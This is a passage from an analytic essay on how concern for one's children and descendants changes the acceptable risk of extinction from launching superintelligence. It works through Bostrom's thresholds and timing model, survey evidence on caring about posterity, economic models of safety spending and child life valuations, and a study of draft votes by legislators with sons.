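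If descendants matter for reasons other than shared genes, perhaps they need not be human. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and the economist Robin Hanson has also argued for seeing AI systems as humanity's descendants. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so Earth's potential for intelligent life would survive. But he also says that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, who include a parent's living children. Parents who lose a daughter get little comfort from the birth of a neighbour's baby, even though the baby is far more like her than any machine would be. AI successors would not give parents back their child or make them grandparents. At most, they would continue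 a line of descent for someone who wants one and defines it broadly enough to include machines.

### How much people care about posterity

On desire theories, unborn descendants matter to a parent's own good only if he wants there to be some. Commenters on Bostrom's paper on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how common and how strong such wishes are. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he had discussed the wish for one's children to be happy, which favours a later launch, and that people may also want their parents to be happy, which favours an earlier one. He left the wish for the world not to end as a possible topic for future work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, considered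 this omission a central failing, because existing people do care about the future of humanity. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom likewise complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations.

Matthew Barnett asked how anyone could test the claim that this concern is strong, and thought almost every measure counted against it. People across the world are having fewer children. How much they save and how willing they are to wait for rewards show little interest in the distant future. Political debate is nearly all about people alive today, and carbon emissions have kept rising despite decades of debate. He accepted that people care especially strongly about their living children and have some concern for humanity's future, but doubted that this concern could outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or saving their parents.

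In a separate exchange, Bostrom said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who have not yet been conceived. Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and expect nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. He added that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such long-term problems than on amenities for people now alive, and that public debt may leave future generations worse off overall. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people than about the living, but said they are still far from indifferent to extinction.

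Falling birth rates are weaker evidence than Barnett suggests. In Becker and Barro's model, altruism is only one influence on fertility, which also falls when technical progress speeds up or social security grows faster. A couple who have one child instead of three may want their family line to continue just as much. Low saving is ambiguous too, because people who expect their grandchildren to be richer than they are have little reason to save for them, but may still care whether they have any. Habryka's example of nuclear waste has a similar weakness. Officials who store it safely are trying not to poison people who will exist anyway, which doesn't show that they want future people to exist. His infertility case is better because nobody dies in it.

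Barnett also quoted *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Only 23% of the British respondents and 19% of the Americans chose the step from 80% to 100%. Barnett correctly quoted the conclusion that, asked in the most straightforward way, people "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". But Schubert and colleagues warn that these answers may not reflect people's considered views, partly because respondents often fail to think about long-term consequences. The British share rose to 50% when respondents were reminded of those consequences, and to 77% when they were told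 of a wonderful future for the survivors' descendants. Someone can also care a great deal about posterity and still think that the deaths of more than six billion people are worse than the loss of the remaining 20% and their descendants.

Another version of the survey, in which the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile but killed nobody, comes close to Habryka's test. Among the British respondents, 47% now thought the last step was the greater one. In the American sample 29% did, compared with 19% in the original version, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Someone thinking only about their own chance of having children, or about their own family line, should choose the first step, which lowers that chance by 80 percentage points, while the last step lowers it by another 20. So many of those who chose the last step were probably concerned about humanity as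 a whole. Some may instead have had a different self-interested concern, which was growing old in a world without young people.

In newer surveys, the priority people give to preventing extinction also varies with the question. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that between 66% and 70% of respondents in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

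Barnett is therefore probably right that most people put the living first, and Habryka is right that most care whether anyone comes after them. Neither the comments nor the surveys show that this concern is self-interested. The most popular reasons in Coleman and colleagues' survey were about humanity's achievements and duties, and none of the questions described here were about people's own grandchildren. A man who longs for grandchildren may himself lose something if they are never born, even if few others share his wish. If he has never wanted any, other people's wishes cannot make their absence a loss to him, though he may still owe something to his daughter, who might want children.

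## How counting relatives changes the acceptable risk of extinction

A parent who counts his living children is staking their lives as well as his own, but a successful launch would also give them what it gives him. If success brings lives of many centuries and the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, counting them hardly changes the acceptable risk of extinction. Counting them matters much more if the extra life is shorter or if he can choose to wait.

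### What the 97% depends on

Bostrom's threshold of about 97% depends only on the ratio between two life expectancies, 40 and 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67%. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that a launch could raise life expectancy even when the risk is high. He also warned that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable.

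Extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many, which is a reason for caution. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He models this with a formula from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is only 1.67 times as valuable. Applied to 40 and 1,400 years, the formula lowers the threshold to about 93%. Pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later, has a larger effect. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years as much as 18, so the threshold drops to 44%. Bostrom does not state these two thresholds, but they follow from his formulas.

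The 97% figure also depends on assuming that the launch happens now or never. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate until the launch, while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, average life expectancy is highest with a delay of about eight months. Long delays do best only when the risk starts very high and safety improves at a moderate rate, because fast progress soon finishes the work and very slow progress means waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to deploy, because researchers can then study that system. In many of his models, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

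The best launch date also varies from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait, so for their own sake they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Parents and children often have opposite interests in the timing.

### Children stand to gain as well as lose

Take an elder with *a* years left and a child with *b*. Let *L* now stand for the years that each of them can expect after a successful launch, let *w* be the kin weight the elder gives the child, and let *x* be the probability that the launch kills them both. Without a launch, the elder's reckoning comes to *a* + *wb* years. With one, it comes to (1 − *x*)(*L* + *wL*). The two are equal when

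*x* = 1 − (*a* + *wb*) / (*L*(1 + *w*)),

and this is the elder's risk threshold. The table gives it for an elder with 10 years left and a child with 70. The figures are illustrations. In the last column, each person's yearly risk of death before the launch is constant.

| Kin weight on the child | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 100 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
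| 0 | 99.3% | 90% | 76% |
| 0.14 | 98.8% | 82.5% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 70% | 61% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 60% | 54% |
| Child's years only | 95% | 30% | 31% |

With 1,400 years of life in prospect, an elder who gives the child as much weight as himself lowers his threshold only from 99.3% to 97.1%. His new threshold is a weighted average of the risks that he and the child could each accept alone, so counting her can only move it towards hers. Her threshold is 95%, since she would gain expected years at any risk below that. Even counting 20 such grandchildren would not bring the elder's threshold below 95%.

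If success brings only 100 more years of life, counting the same child lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 90% to 60%, because she already has 70 years ahead of her and would gain only 30. Discounting future years has a similar effect, because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of her next few decades. Counting children therefore changes the acceptable risk a great deal for someone who expects a modest gain or cares much less about the distant future, but only a little for someone who expects 1,400 years and doesn't discount them.

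If dying to save the child is to count as a sacrifice for this elder, the share of her good that is also his own must stay below 10/70, or about 0.14. If he accepts that limit and considers only his extended self-interest, his threshold cannot fall below 82.5% in the 100-year case, as the row for a kin weight of 0.14 shows. To reach 60%, he needs reasons beyond his own good, such as love for the child or a duty to her.

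One commenter on Bostrom's paper asked what parent would take years of life from their children. But for a child with 70 years ahead of her, a launch that would bring 1,400 years if it succeeded increases her expected years at any risk below 95%. The objection must therefore be that a parent should not simply maximise a child's expected years. If her mother refuses a 10% risk of death for her and judges by expected value, she must think 1,400 years would be at most 11% better than 70, because a 90% chance of something 11% better is worth about the same as 70 certain years. Some parents may think that, and others would say they shouldn't risk a child's life for extra years she doesn't need, but the column for 1,400 years represents neither group.

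Counting children matters most on a view that Bostrom describes but rejects, in which years beyond about 70 add little to the value of a life. Leaving aside any improvement in the quality of life, a man of 75 then has almost nothing to gain or lose from the launch of superintelligence. His ten-year-old granddaughter has 60 valuable years ahead, and a successful launch can only make her more likely to live them. If she would otherwise expect 57 of the 60, the highest extinction risk acceptable for her is 1 − 57/60, or 5%. Her grandfather can accept almost any risk if he ignores her, but hardly any if he gives her appreciable weight. Bostrom thinks extra years seem worthless in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and poor prospects, which superintelligence could remedy.

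The formula also assumes that the child would get the same medicine as the elder. Another commenter doubted that life extension would reach anyone outside a small elite. A child who never received the treatment would share the danger of the launch without gaining any extra years. A developer's own children, however, would presumably be among the first to benefit.

### When waiting reduces the risk

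Suppose that waiting 20 years to launch would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, and that success brings 1,400 years at either date. An elder with an average of 10 years left can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years, if the launch is immediate. If his death rate is constant, he has only a 13.5% chance of surviving the wait, so waiting reduces his expectation to 189 years, about 9 before the launch and 180 after it. (His chance of dying each year is then 9.5%; at exactly 10%, he would expect about 170 years.) A child with a 99.5% chance of surviving the wait can expect 1,120 years if the launch is immediate and 1,343 if it is delayed.

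Waiting therefore loses the elder 931 years and gains the child 223. He should prefer it only if 223*w* is more than 931, which requires a kin weight above about 4.2, or five such grandchildren who each count as much as he does. These figures are also illustrative, but the reason behind them is general. The delay cuts the elder's chance of ever enjoying the long life from 80% to 13%, but raises the child's only from 80% to about 95%. The required weight falls if success brings fewer years. If it brought 100, a kin weight of about 1.7 would be enough, or two grandchildren at a weight of 1.

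Many grandparents would find the first result hard to accept. A grandmother with a kin weight of 1 would give her life for her only grandchild, since she would lose 10 years and the child would keep 70. Yet the same kin weight implies that she should want the launch now, even though waiting would cut the child's risk from 20% to 5%. If she would rather wait, she probably doesn't think that 1,400 more years of her own life are worth 140 times as much as the 10 she has.

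Most parents of young children have more than 10 years left to live. In this example, anyone with more than about an 83% chance of living another 20 years gains expected years of life by waiting, even before counting relatives. Healthy 40-year-olds in rich countries generally have a better chance than that. A parent in that position who wants the launch now for self-interested reasons has misjudged his own prospects as well as his child's.

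The effect of counting a child is easier to see when the delay can be any length. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the best delay for someone with the average 40 years left is eight months. If this person has one child, with a death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, Bostrom's timing formula gives a best delay for the two together of about four years at a kin weight of 0.5 and about seven at a weight of 1. With two such children at a weight of 1, the best delay is between 11 and 12 years, when the risk at launch is about 6%.

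A commenter on Bostrom's paper used the same model to ask what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and those making the sacrifice could still expect 1,008 years of life. Another commenter thought that the conclusions would change dramatically for someone who cared about "even just your kids". That is right about the best launch date in cases like this one, but it is right about the choice between launching now and never launching only if the prize is much smaller than 1,400 years.

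The eight months rests on a doubtful simplification. In the model, 2.5% of people die every year, which gives them an average of 40 more years but leaves four in ten dead within 20. By the paper's own figure, though, 170,000 people die each day. That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the eight billion people alive, most of whom are still well short of old age. At that rate, the best delay in the same case would be about 11 years with no extra weight for children, and about 18 with one child at a weight of 1. Both delays would be somewhat shorter if the model allowed for people ageing as they wait. A child adds six or seven years at either death rate.

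### Whether love of children and love of parents cancel out

In a section called "Other-focused prudential concerns", Bostrom says that love for one's grandchildren favours delay while love for one's parents favours speed, and suggests that concern for kin might come to "roughly a wash". He finds the effect of friendship equally unclear, since the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young have not met many people yet.

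If the old and the young care about each other equally, simple algebra supports him. Let *E* be what an elder gains or loses by waiting, and *C* what a child gains or loses. With a kin weight of *w* on both sides, waiting is worth *E* + *wC* to the elder and *C* + *wE* to the child. The total is

(1 + *w*)(*E* + *C*).

Whatever the weight, this has the same sign as *E* + *C*, the total for two people who care only about themselves. Caring about each other raises each person's stake but doesn't change which date is best for the two of them together.

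But these effects cancel only in the total across people. In the example of the 20-year wait, *E* is −931 and *C* is 223, so the elder would favor waiting only if his kin weight were above about 4.2, while the child would stop favoring it at a weight of about 0.24. A man working out his own extended self-interest still has to count his grandchildren, even if a young woman's love for her parents balances his love for them in the total, because his sum includes only his own relatives.

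Bostrom assumes that the young and the old care equally about each other, and cites no evidence for it. There are reasons to think that the old care more, though none of them measures the difference. Aristotle thought that parents love more than they are loved, and few people think that children owe their parents as much as parents owe their children on Broad's account of common sense. Parent and child are equally related to each other, but a young daughter will usually have more future offspring than her ageing mother, so by Hamilton's rule selection should favour help from older to younger generations.

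Even a large difference in how much the old and the young care about each other would not always change the result. In the example, even if the young cared nothing for the old, the old would have to give each child a weight of more than about 3.2 for the total to favour waiting. Where the gains and losses are closer to balance, a modest bias towards children would determine the date.

A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's total includes everyone's interests, including infants', but only some people take part in real decisions. The total counts a child once for her own sake and again through the people who love her. In a boardroom or an election, she counts only if adults choose to consider her. If her grandfather alone decides, the relevant sum is *E* + *wC*, which counts the child's years only in proportion to his kin weight, *w*. Adults' concern for children therefore partly makes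 up for the children's absence. Concern for elderly parents does this only if the parents are too ill to take part themselves.

The decider's age and which of his relatives are alive also matter. A man of 45 might have one parent with 10 years left and two young children. In the example, his parent loses 931 years by waiting, and his children gain 446 between them. Setting his own prospects aside, he should favour waiting only if he gives each child more than about twice the weight he gives his parent. If his parents are dead, counting his relatives only favours waiting. He could therefore favour an early launch while his mother is alive and a later one after she dies, even if nothing about the technology or his children has changed.

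Bostrom sees a risk that deployment will be postponed endlessly. If the people with influence over it are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may prefer to wait for decades, and a new generation with its own reasons for delay may then replace them. Parents of young children would be such a group, because there are always new ones. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that could choose the date freely.

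Bostrom also considers a prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. If the old are worse off because they have fewer years left, their interests get extra weight, which generally favours an early launch. But if their interests include the people they love, the extra weight extends to those people too, who are younger on average and can wait longer. Bostrom calls the resulting shift towards delay subtle.

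### What a sum of expected years leaves out

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that his simple model then treats a 97% risk of extinction as no worse than killing 97% of people to give the rest very long lives. Almost everyone would call the killing horrible, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the extinction risk is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

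His reply concerns morality and inequality, but a parent has a further reason to distinguish the two deals. A family of five might face a choice between a 20% chance that all of them die and the certain death of one member picked at random. If every member has the same number of years left, the expected loss is the same, and the threshold formula treats the options as equal. Some parents would prefer the first because nobody in the family would be left grieving. Others would prefer the second because four of the five would certainly survive. Either preference is reasonable, but a formula that only adds up expected years can't represent it. This omission is serious because extinction is the extreme case of everyone dying together.

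Haggstrom reads Bostrom's passage on relatives as saying that people mostly care about those who care about them, so these concerns cancel out. Mutual care may still be unequal, but he does not press that point. He objects that Bostrom neglects future generations and calculates people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the person to be astonished by the question rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, though he offers no survey to support this.

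Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When another critic complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that decision whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not justify a developer in treating a favourable result as permission to go ahead.

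If Haggstrom's guess about ordinary people is right, most of them put little value on centuries beyond a normal life. The 1,400-year column then overstates what they would gain, and something like the 100-year column better reflects how they see the bet. Leaving out children also causes a larger error in the 100-year column, where giving a child equal weight lowers the elder's threshold by 30 percentage points, compared with about 2 in the 1,400-year column.

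## How economists count a parent's concern

Economists usually measure a parent's concern by what the parent would give up for the child, expressed in money. A mother may pay for a safer car seat because she dreads the grief of losing her son, or because she wants him to live. She pays the same amount either way, but only the first reason is about her own good.

### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects your own welfare, as when knowing about other people's torture makes you sick. Commitment is acting for others even at a cost to your own welfare, as when the torture doesn't upset you but you take risks to stop it because it is wrong. Sen calls behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person shares the pleasure and pain of others and may gain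 by helping them.

Parents show both sympathy and commitment, in Sen's terms. Sympathy explains why bereavement is so bad for them, but it can't explain why they prefer dying separately from their children to dying with them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that Sen's definition requires a person to know how the other is faring, and that a mistaken belief is not enough. A parent who dies with his children never learns how they fared, so their deaths add nothing to his loss through sympathy, just as they add nothing on a hedonist view.

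Sympathy doesn't change the gambler's calculation much either. Suppose his children's happiness makes every year of his life a fifth better. The 40 years he would have anyway and the 1,400 he might gain improve in the same proportion, so Bostrom's threshold stays at about 97%.

A parent who turns down a personally beneficial bet because it endangers his children is therefore acting from commitment. Peacock argues that commitment depends on why someone acts, not on whether they expect to lose by it. If so, a father who pays to protect his daughter for her own sake can be acting from commitment even if paying also eases his mind. Commitment would then seem to include acting from what Wolf calls reasons of love, as well as from duty.

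### What a selfish person would spend on safety

Jones's baseline leaves out commitment and sympathy alike. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He imagines a typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, *c*. The risk, *δ*(*x*), falls as spending rises, and the catastrophe either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to make

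*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

as large as possible. Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life after the danger has passed, and *β* discounts that value because it comes later. Spending should rise until another dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it saves in expected life. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this means that

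*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. The value of a statistical life is the sum people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. US agencies put it at about $10 million. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so the multiple is about 180. Jones uses deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and gets spending of about 1.8% of GDP.

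His full model gives a much higher figure. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, of which even unlimited spending could remove only half. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, leaving a risk of 0.67%. If a life is worth only $5 million, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

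Jones then adds a modest degree of altruism by including one future generation, as large as today's population. He values each of its members' lives at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them. Optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

Nobody knows the risk or how much spending would reduce it, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for both. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP in the selfish case and 18.4% with modest altruism. In a third of the selfish runs, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With altruism, that share fell to 15%. These figures come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones repeated the simulation results in slides that August. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the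 conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

### Where living children fit

A parent's living children fit neither of Jones's two cases, since they are not the person whose remaining life is *V* or a future generation. The model can easily include them, because a person has more at stake when they also value someone else's survival.

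Suppose every adult has one child and values the child's life at twice their own. The amount at stake is then the same as in Jones's altruistic case, so optimal spending is again about 29.5% of GDP. (It is about 27% if the child's value, like the parent's, is discounted for the ten years before the danger comes.) By Jones's formula, a second child valued the same way raises the figure only to about 35%, because by then spending has already removed most of the risk it can, and each further dollar comes out of a smaller budget.

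Counting a child makes the clearest difference where a selfish person would spend nothing. In Jones's approximation, spending on safety is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by the value of the lives it could save, is more than 1. With the baseline risk of 1%, this product is 3. If the risk were 0.2%, it would be 0.6, and a selfish person would spend nothing. For the parent of one child, it would be 1.8, so that parent would want some spending.

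Jones's typical person is also selfish in an unusual way, because he sets the same level of spending for everyone. One person who gave up 15.8% of his income would barely change the risk, and nearly all his safety would come from other people's spending. The result therefore shows what selfish people would gain from a common tax, not what any of them would do alone. Parents have more at stake, but their own spending would barely reduce the risk either. The head of an AI company, however, may noticeably change the risk through his own decisions.

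Jones's slides also summarise his earlier work on how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. He found that even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved death rates. He explains that each person dies either of a disease such as cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. That is true for someone who cares only about their own death. But a father who dies of cancer normally leaves his children alive, while an AI catastrophe would kill them too, so if he gives them any weight he can't treat the two risks as interchangeable.

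### What governments already have reason to spend

Cost-benefit analysis counts children whether or not anyone loves them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use it to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter.

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over a century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. After allowing for people who would survive or die of something else first, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car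 accident. They describe the AI estimates as the most speculative. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 to each American.

Shulman and Thornley think this is a better basis for policy than the value of all the people who might live in the future. That value could be large enough to justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley would still let governments fund things that mainly help future people, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, as far as people alive today are willing to pay for them.

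In this analysis, an eight-year-old counts because she is one of the people at risk, whether or not her father is concerned for her. But economists have used parents' concern to decide how much a child's life should count.

### What parents would pay

Children have little money and may not understand small risks, so economists ask parents what they would pay to protect them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) summarised the evidence in *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024). In five studies, the value placed on reducing a child's risk of death was 1.2 to 2.9 times the value for an adult, with a midpoint of about 2. The only nationwide US study, by James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger in 2010, gave a ratio of 2. CPSC therefore set the value of a statistical life at $13 million for adults and $26 million for children.

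The evidence behind this was thin. CPSC relied on a review it had commissioned, *Valuing Reductions in Fatal Risks to Children* (Raich, Baxter and colleagues, 2018), and on a later journal version, *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019), which found ratios from 0.6 to 2.9, most of them above 1.5. All five studies asked people what they would pay in imaginary situations. Someone who would pay $900 to cut a risk by 0.01 percentage points should pay about $1,800 to cut it by twice as much, but only two of the five studies passed a test of this kind. CPSC replied that insensitivity to the size of the risk reduction need not distort the ratio between children and adults. That is reasonable, but it doesn't much help anyone who wants to use the dollar amounts themselves.

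In February 2026, CPSC withdrew the guidance and returned to a single value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that some of the surveys covered only parents in Milan or Orlando, that they concerned deaths from illness rather than unsafe products, and that the value of a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday. The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi had opposed the higher value in an article for the Cato Institute. They accept that children have more years to lose, but point out that government agencies have generally not valued lives by the years remaining.

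These are good reasons for a regulator to be careful, but they don't show that parents value their own safety at least as much as their children's. They suggest that the ratio is uncertain and probably changes with age. *Willingness to pay for improving fatality risks and asthma symptoms* reports a survey of parents and other adults about a hypothetical asthma treatment. The estimated value of a statistical life was highest at age four, at $14.1 million, and fell to $3.7 million by age 30.

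Because a child has more years left, parents who would pay twice as much for a child's safety as for their own appear to give a year of the child's life about the same weight as a year of theirs. For a parent with 40 years left and a child with 70, a ratio of 2 implies a kin weight of about 1.14. In its 2024 guidance, CPSC gave an infant about 79 years of life expectancy and a 48-year-old, the average American adult, about 34. With those figures the kin weight is about 0.85, or 1.2 if future years are discounted at 2%.

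That is well above the limit of about 0.29 for a father of two. If any more of his concern for his children belonged to his own good, dying to save them both would not be a sacrifice. At a kin weight of 1.14, his own good can account for at most a quarter of what he would pay for each child.

### A family's stake in a 1% risk

These figures allow a rough calculation for a parent facing a 1% risk of extinction. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the risk to the parent is valued at 1% of that, or $100,000. If the parent weighs a child's risk twice as heavily as their own, each child adds $200,000. The last column shows how much of the total can count as the parent's own good, under the same assumption about sacrifice and leaving grief aside.

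| Living children | Total cost of a 1% risk | Most that can be the parent's own good |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Two | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The last column stops rising because, on that assumption, all the children together can add at most the value of the parent's own life to the parent's loss. Counting children can therefore at most double the stake for someone who considers only extended self-interest. The remaining $300,000 in the last row has to come from love, duty or some other concern for the children themselves.

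Few families could pay such sums. Spread over 20 years, $500,000 is $25,000 a year for one parent. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to avoid much smaller risks, often around one in 10,000, and people run out of money before they can pay a hundred times as much for a risk a hundred times larger. The table is therefore more useful for comparing parents with people who have no children than for predicting what either group would pay.

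The $100,000 for the parent's own life may also include some concern for the children. *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions* reports that younger parents would pay more than non-parents to reduce their own health risks, and that the amount increases with the number of children. One likely reason is that they want to live to raise their children. But if parent and children die together, no child is left without a parent. So if the $100,000 partly reflects the fear of leaving children behind, adding the full value of the children's lives to it somewhat overstates the parent's loss.

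### When concern counts a child twice

Suppose a government official wants to know what the 1% risk costs a family with two parents and two children, and each parent answers $500,000. If the official adds both answers, plus $100,000 for each child as a citizen, the total is $1.2 million. If the official counts each of the four lives once at $100,000, the total is $400,000.

Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, shows that analysts can approve a project that leaves everyone worse off if they add people's concern for one another to the value they place on their own benefits. For example, Alice and Bob share a flat and can rent a larger one for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study, and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. They are fond of each other, so each would also pay $50 for the other to have the extra room. The benefits seem to total $300, which is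 more than the extra rent. But if they split that rent equally, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, so both are worse off and each also regrets the other's loss.

The analyst who got $300 counted Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret that he has to pay for it. If she gives his gains and losses half the weight of her own, and he does the same for her, then each of them gains or loses

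1.5 × ($100 − half the extra rent).

Affection increases the net gain from a good deal and the net loss from a bad one, but it doesn't change whether the deal is worthwhile. The same is true of the total for an elder and a child who care equally about each other. Bergstrom's rule is therefore to add up only what each person would pay for their own benefit. Including what people would pay for others' benefit can change the total greatly. In a survey by Viscusi and colleagues in Greensboro, North Carolina, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

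The rule depends on what people care about. Bergstrom assumes that Alice cares about Bob's well-being as Bob himself sees it, including what he has to pay. The economist Michael Jones-Lee considered people who care specifically about others' safety. Many parents do, such as a mother who makes her son wear a cycle helmet he would rather not wear. Jones-Lee found that in such cases the right value lies between what people would pay for their own safety and the larger total that includes their concern for others.

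Even when people respect each other's preferences, the rule can reject a project that everyone would welcome. A father may gladly accept a loss to himself because his daughter gains from it. Bergstrom proves that, under some technical assumptions, private values still show whether a small change in a public good could benefit everyone, provided nobody could make everyone better off simply by giving money away. A programme that slightly reduces the risk of extinction may count as a small change, but a launch that might kill everyone does not.

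The rule also applies only if the total already includes the people in question. If a parent's payment is the only measure of what a child's safety is worth, leaving it out leaves the child uncounted. Similarly, adding what people would pay for the sake of future generations doesn't count anyone twice if the analysis otherwise gives future people no value. When it withdrew the higher value for children, CPSC (2026) described the earlier policy as "double-counting the lives of children". But that policy counted each child once, at a higher value, so even if it was mistaken, it did not make the error Bergstrom describes.

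None of this gives a gambler a reason to leave his children out of his own reckoning. Bergstrom's rule is for adding up several people's valuations. The gambler is working out only his own, and his children enter it only through his concern for them.

He has to count her losses as well as her gains. If he spends $200,000 on her safety, she can't inherit it, and if he delays a launch to protect her, she may wait longer for a medicine she needs. He also risks counting her twice within his own sum. If $200,000 is the most he would pay to remove the 1% risk to her, it already includes what he would pay out of love, duty and the wish to see her grow up. He can argue about how much of that $200,000 reflects his own good, but he shouldn't add another $200,000 for each new reason he finds to care about her.

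## Evidence on how having children changes decisions about danger

The parents who put a price on their children's safety were answering questions about hypothetical risks. Members of the US Congress voted repeatedly between 1917 and 1974 on whether and how to draft young men into the armed forces, and some had draft-age sons for whom the risk was real.

### Votes on the draft

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, compared legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. Chance decides a child's sex, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. The researchers found 248 roll-call votes on conscription from the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and used newspaper reports of the time to work out which side favoured the draft. This could be hard to tell from the measure itself. In 1917, isolationists supported an amendment that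 would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill did not wait for volunteers at all. Of the 248 votes, 140 had a clear direction. The 2,287 legislators who cast them had 5,737 children.

Legislators supported conscription 58% of the time. McGuirk and colleagues compared legislators with the same numbers of sons and daughters, and found that having a draft-age son rather than a draft-age daughter made them 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to support it. The effect was 6 to 11 points when the researchers followed the same legislators as their children moved in and out of draft age. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons sided with well-known hawks as often as the others did, so they had not simply turned against war. For comparison, legislators aligned with the president's party were about 11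 points more likely to support conscription.

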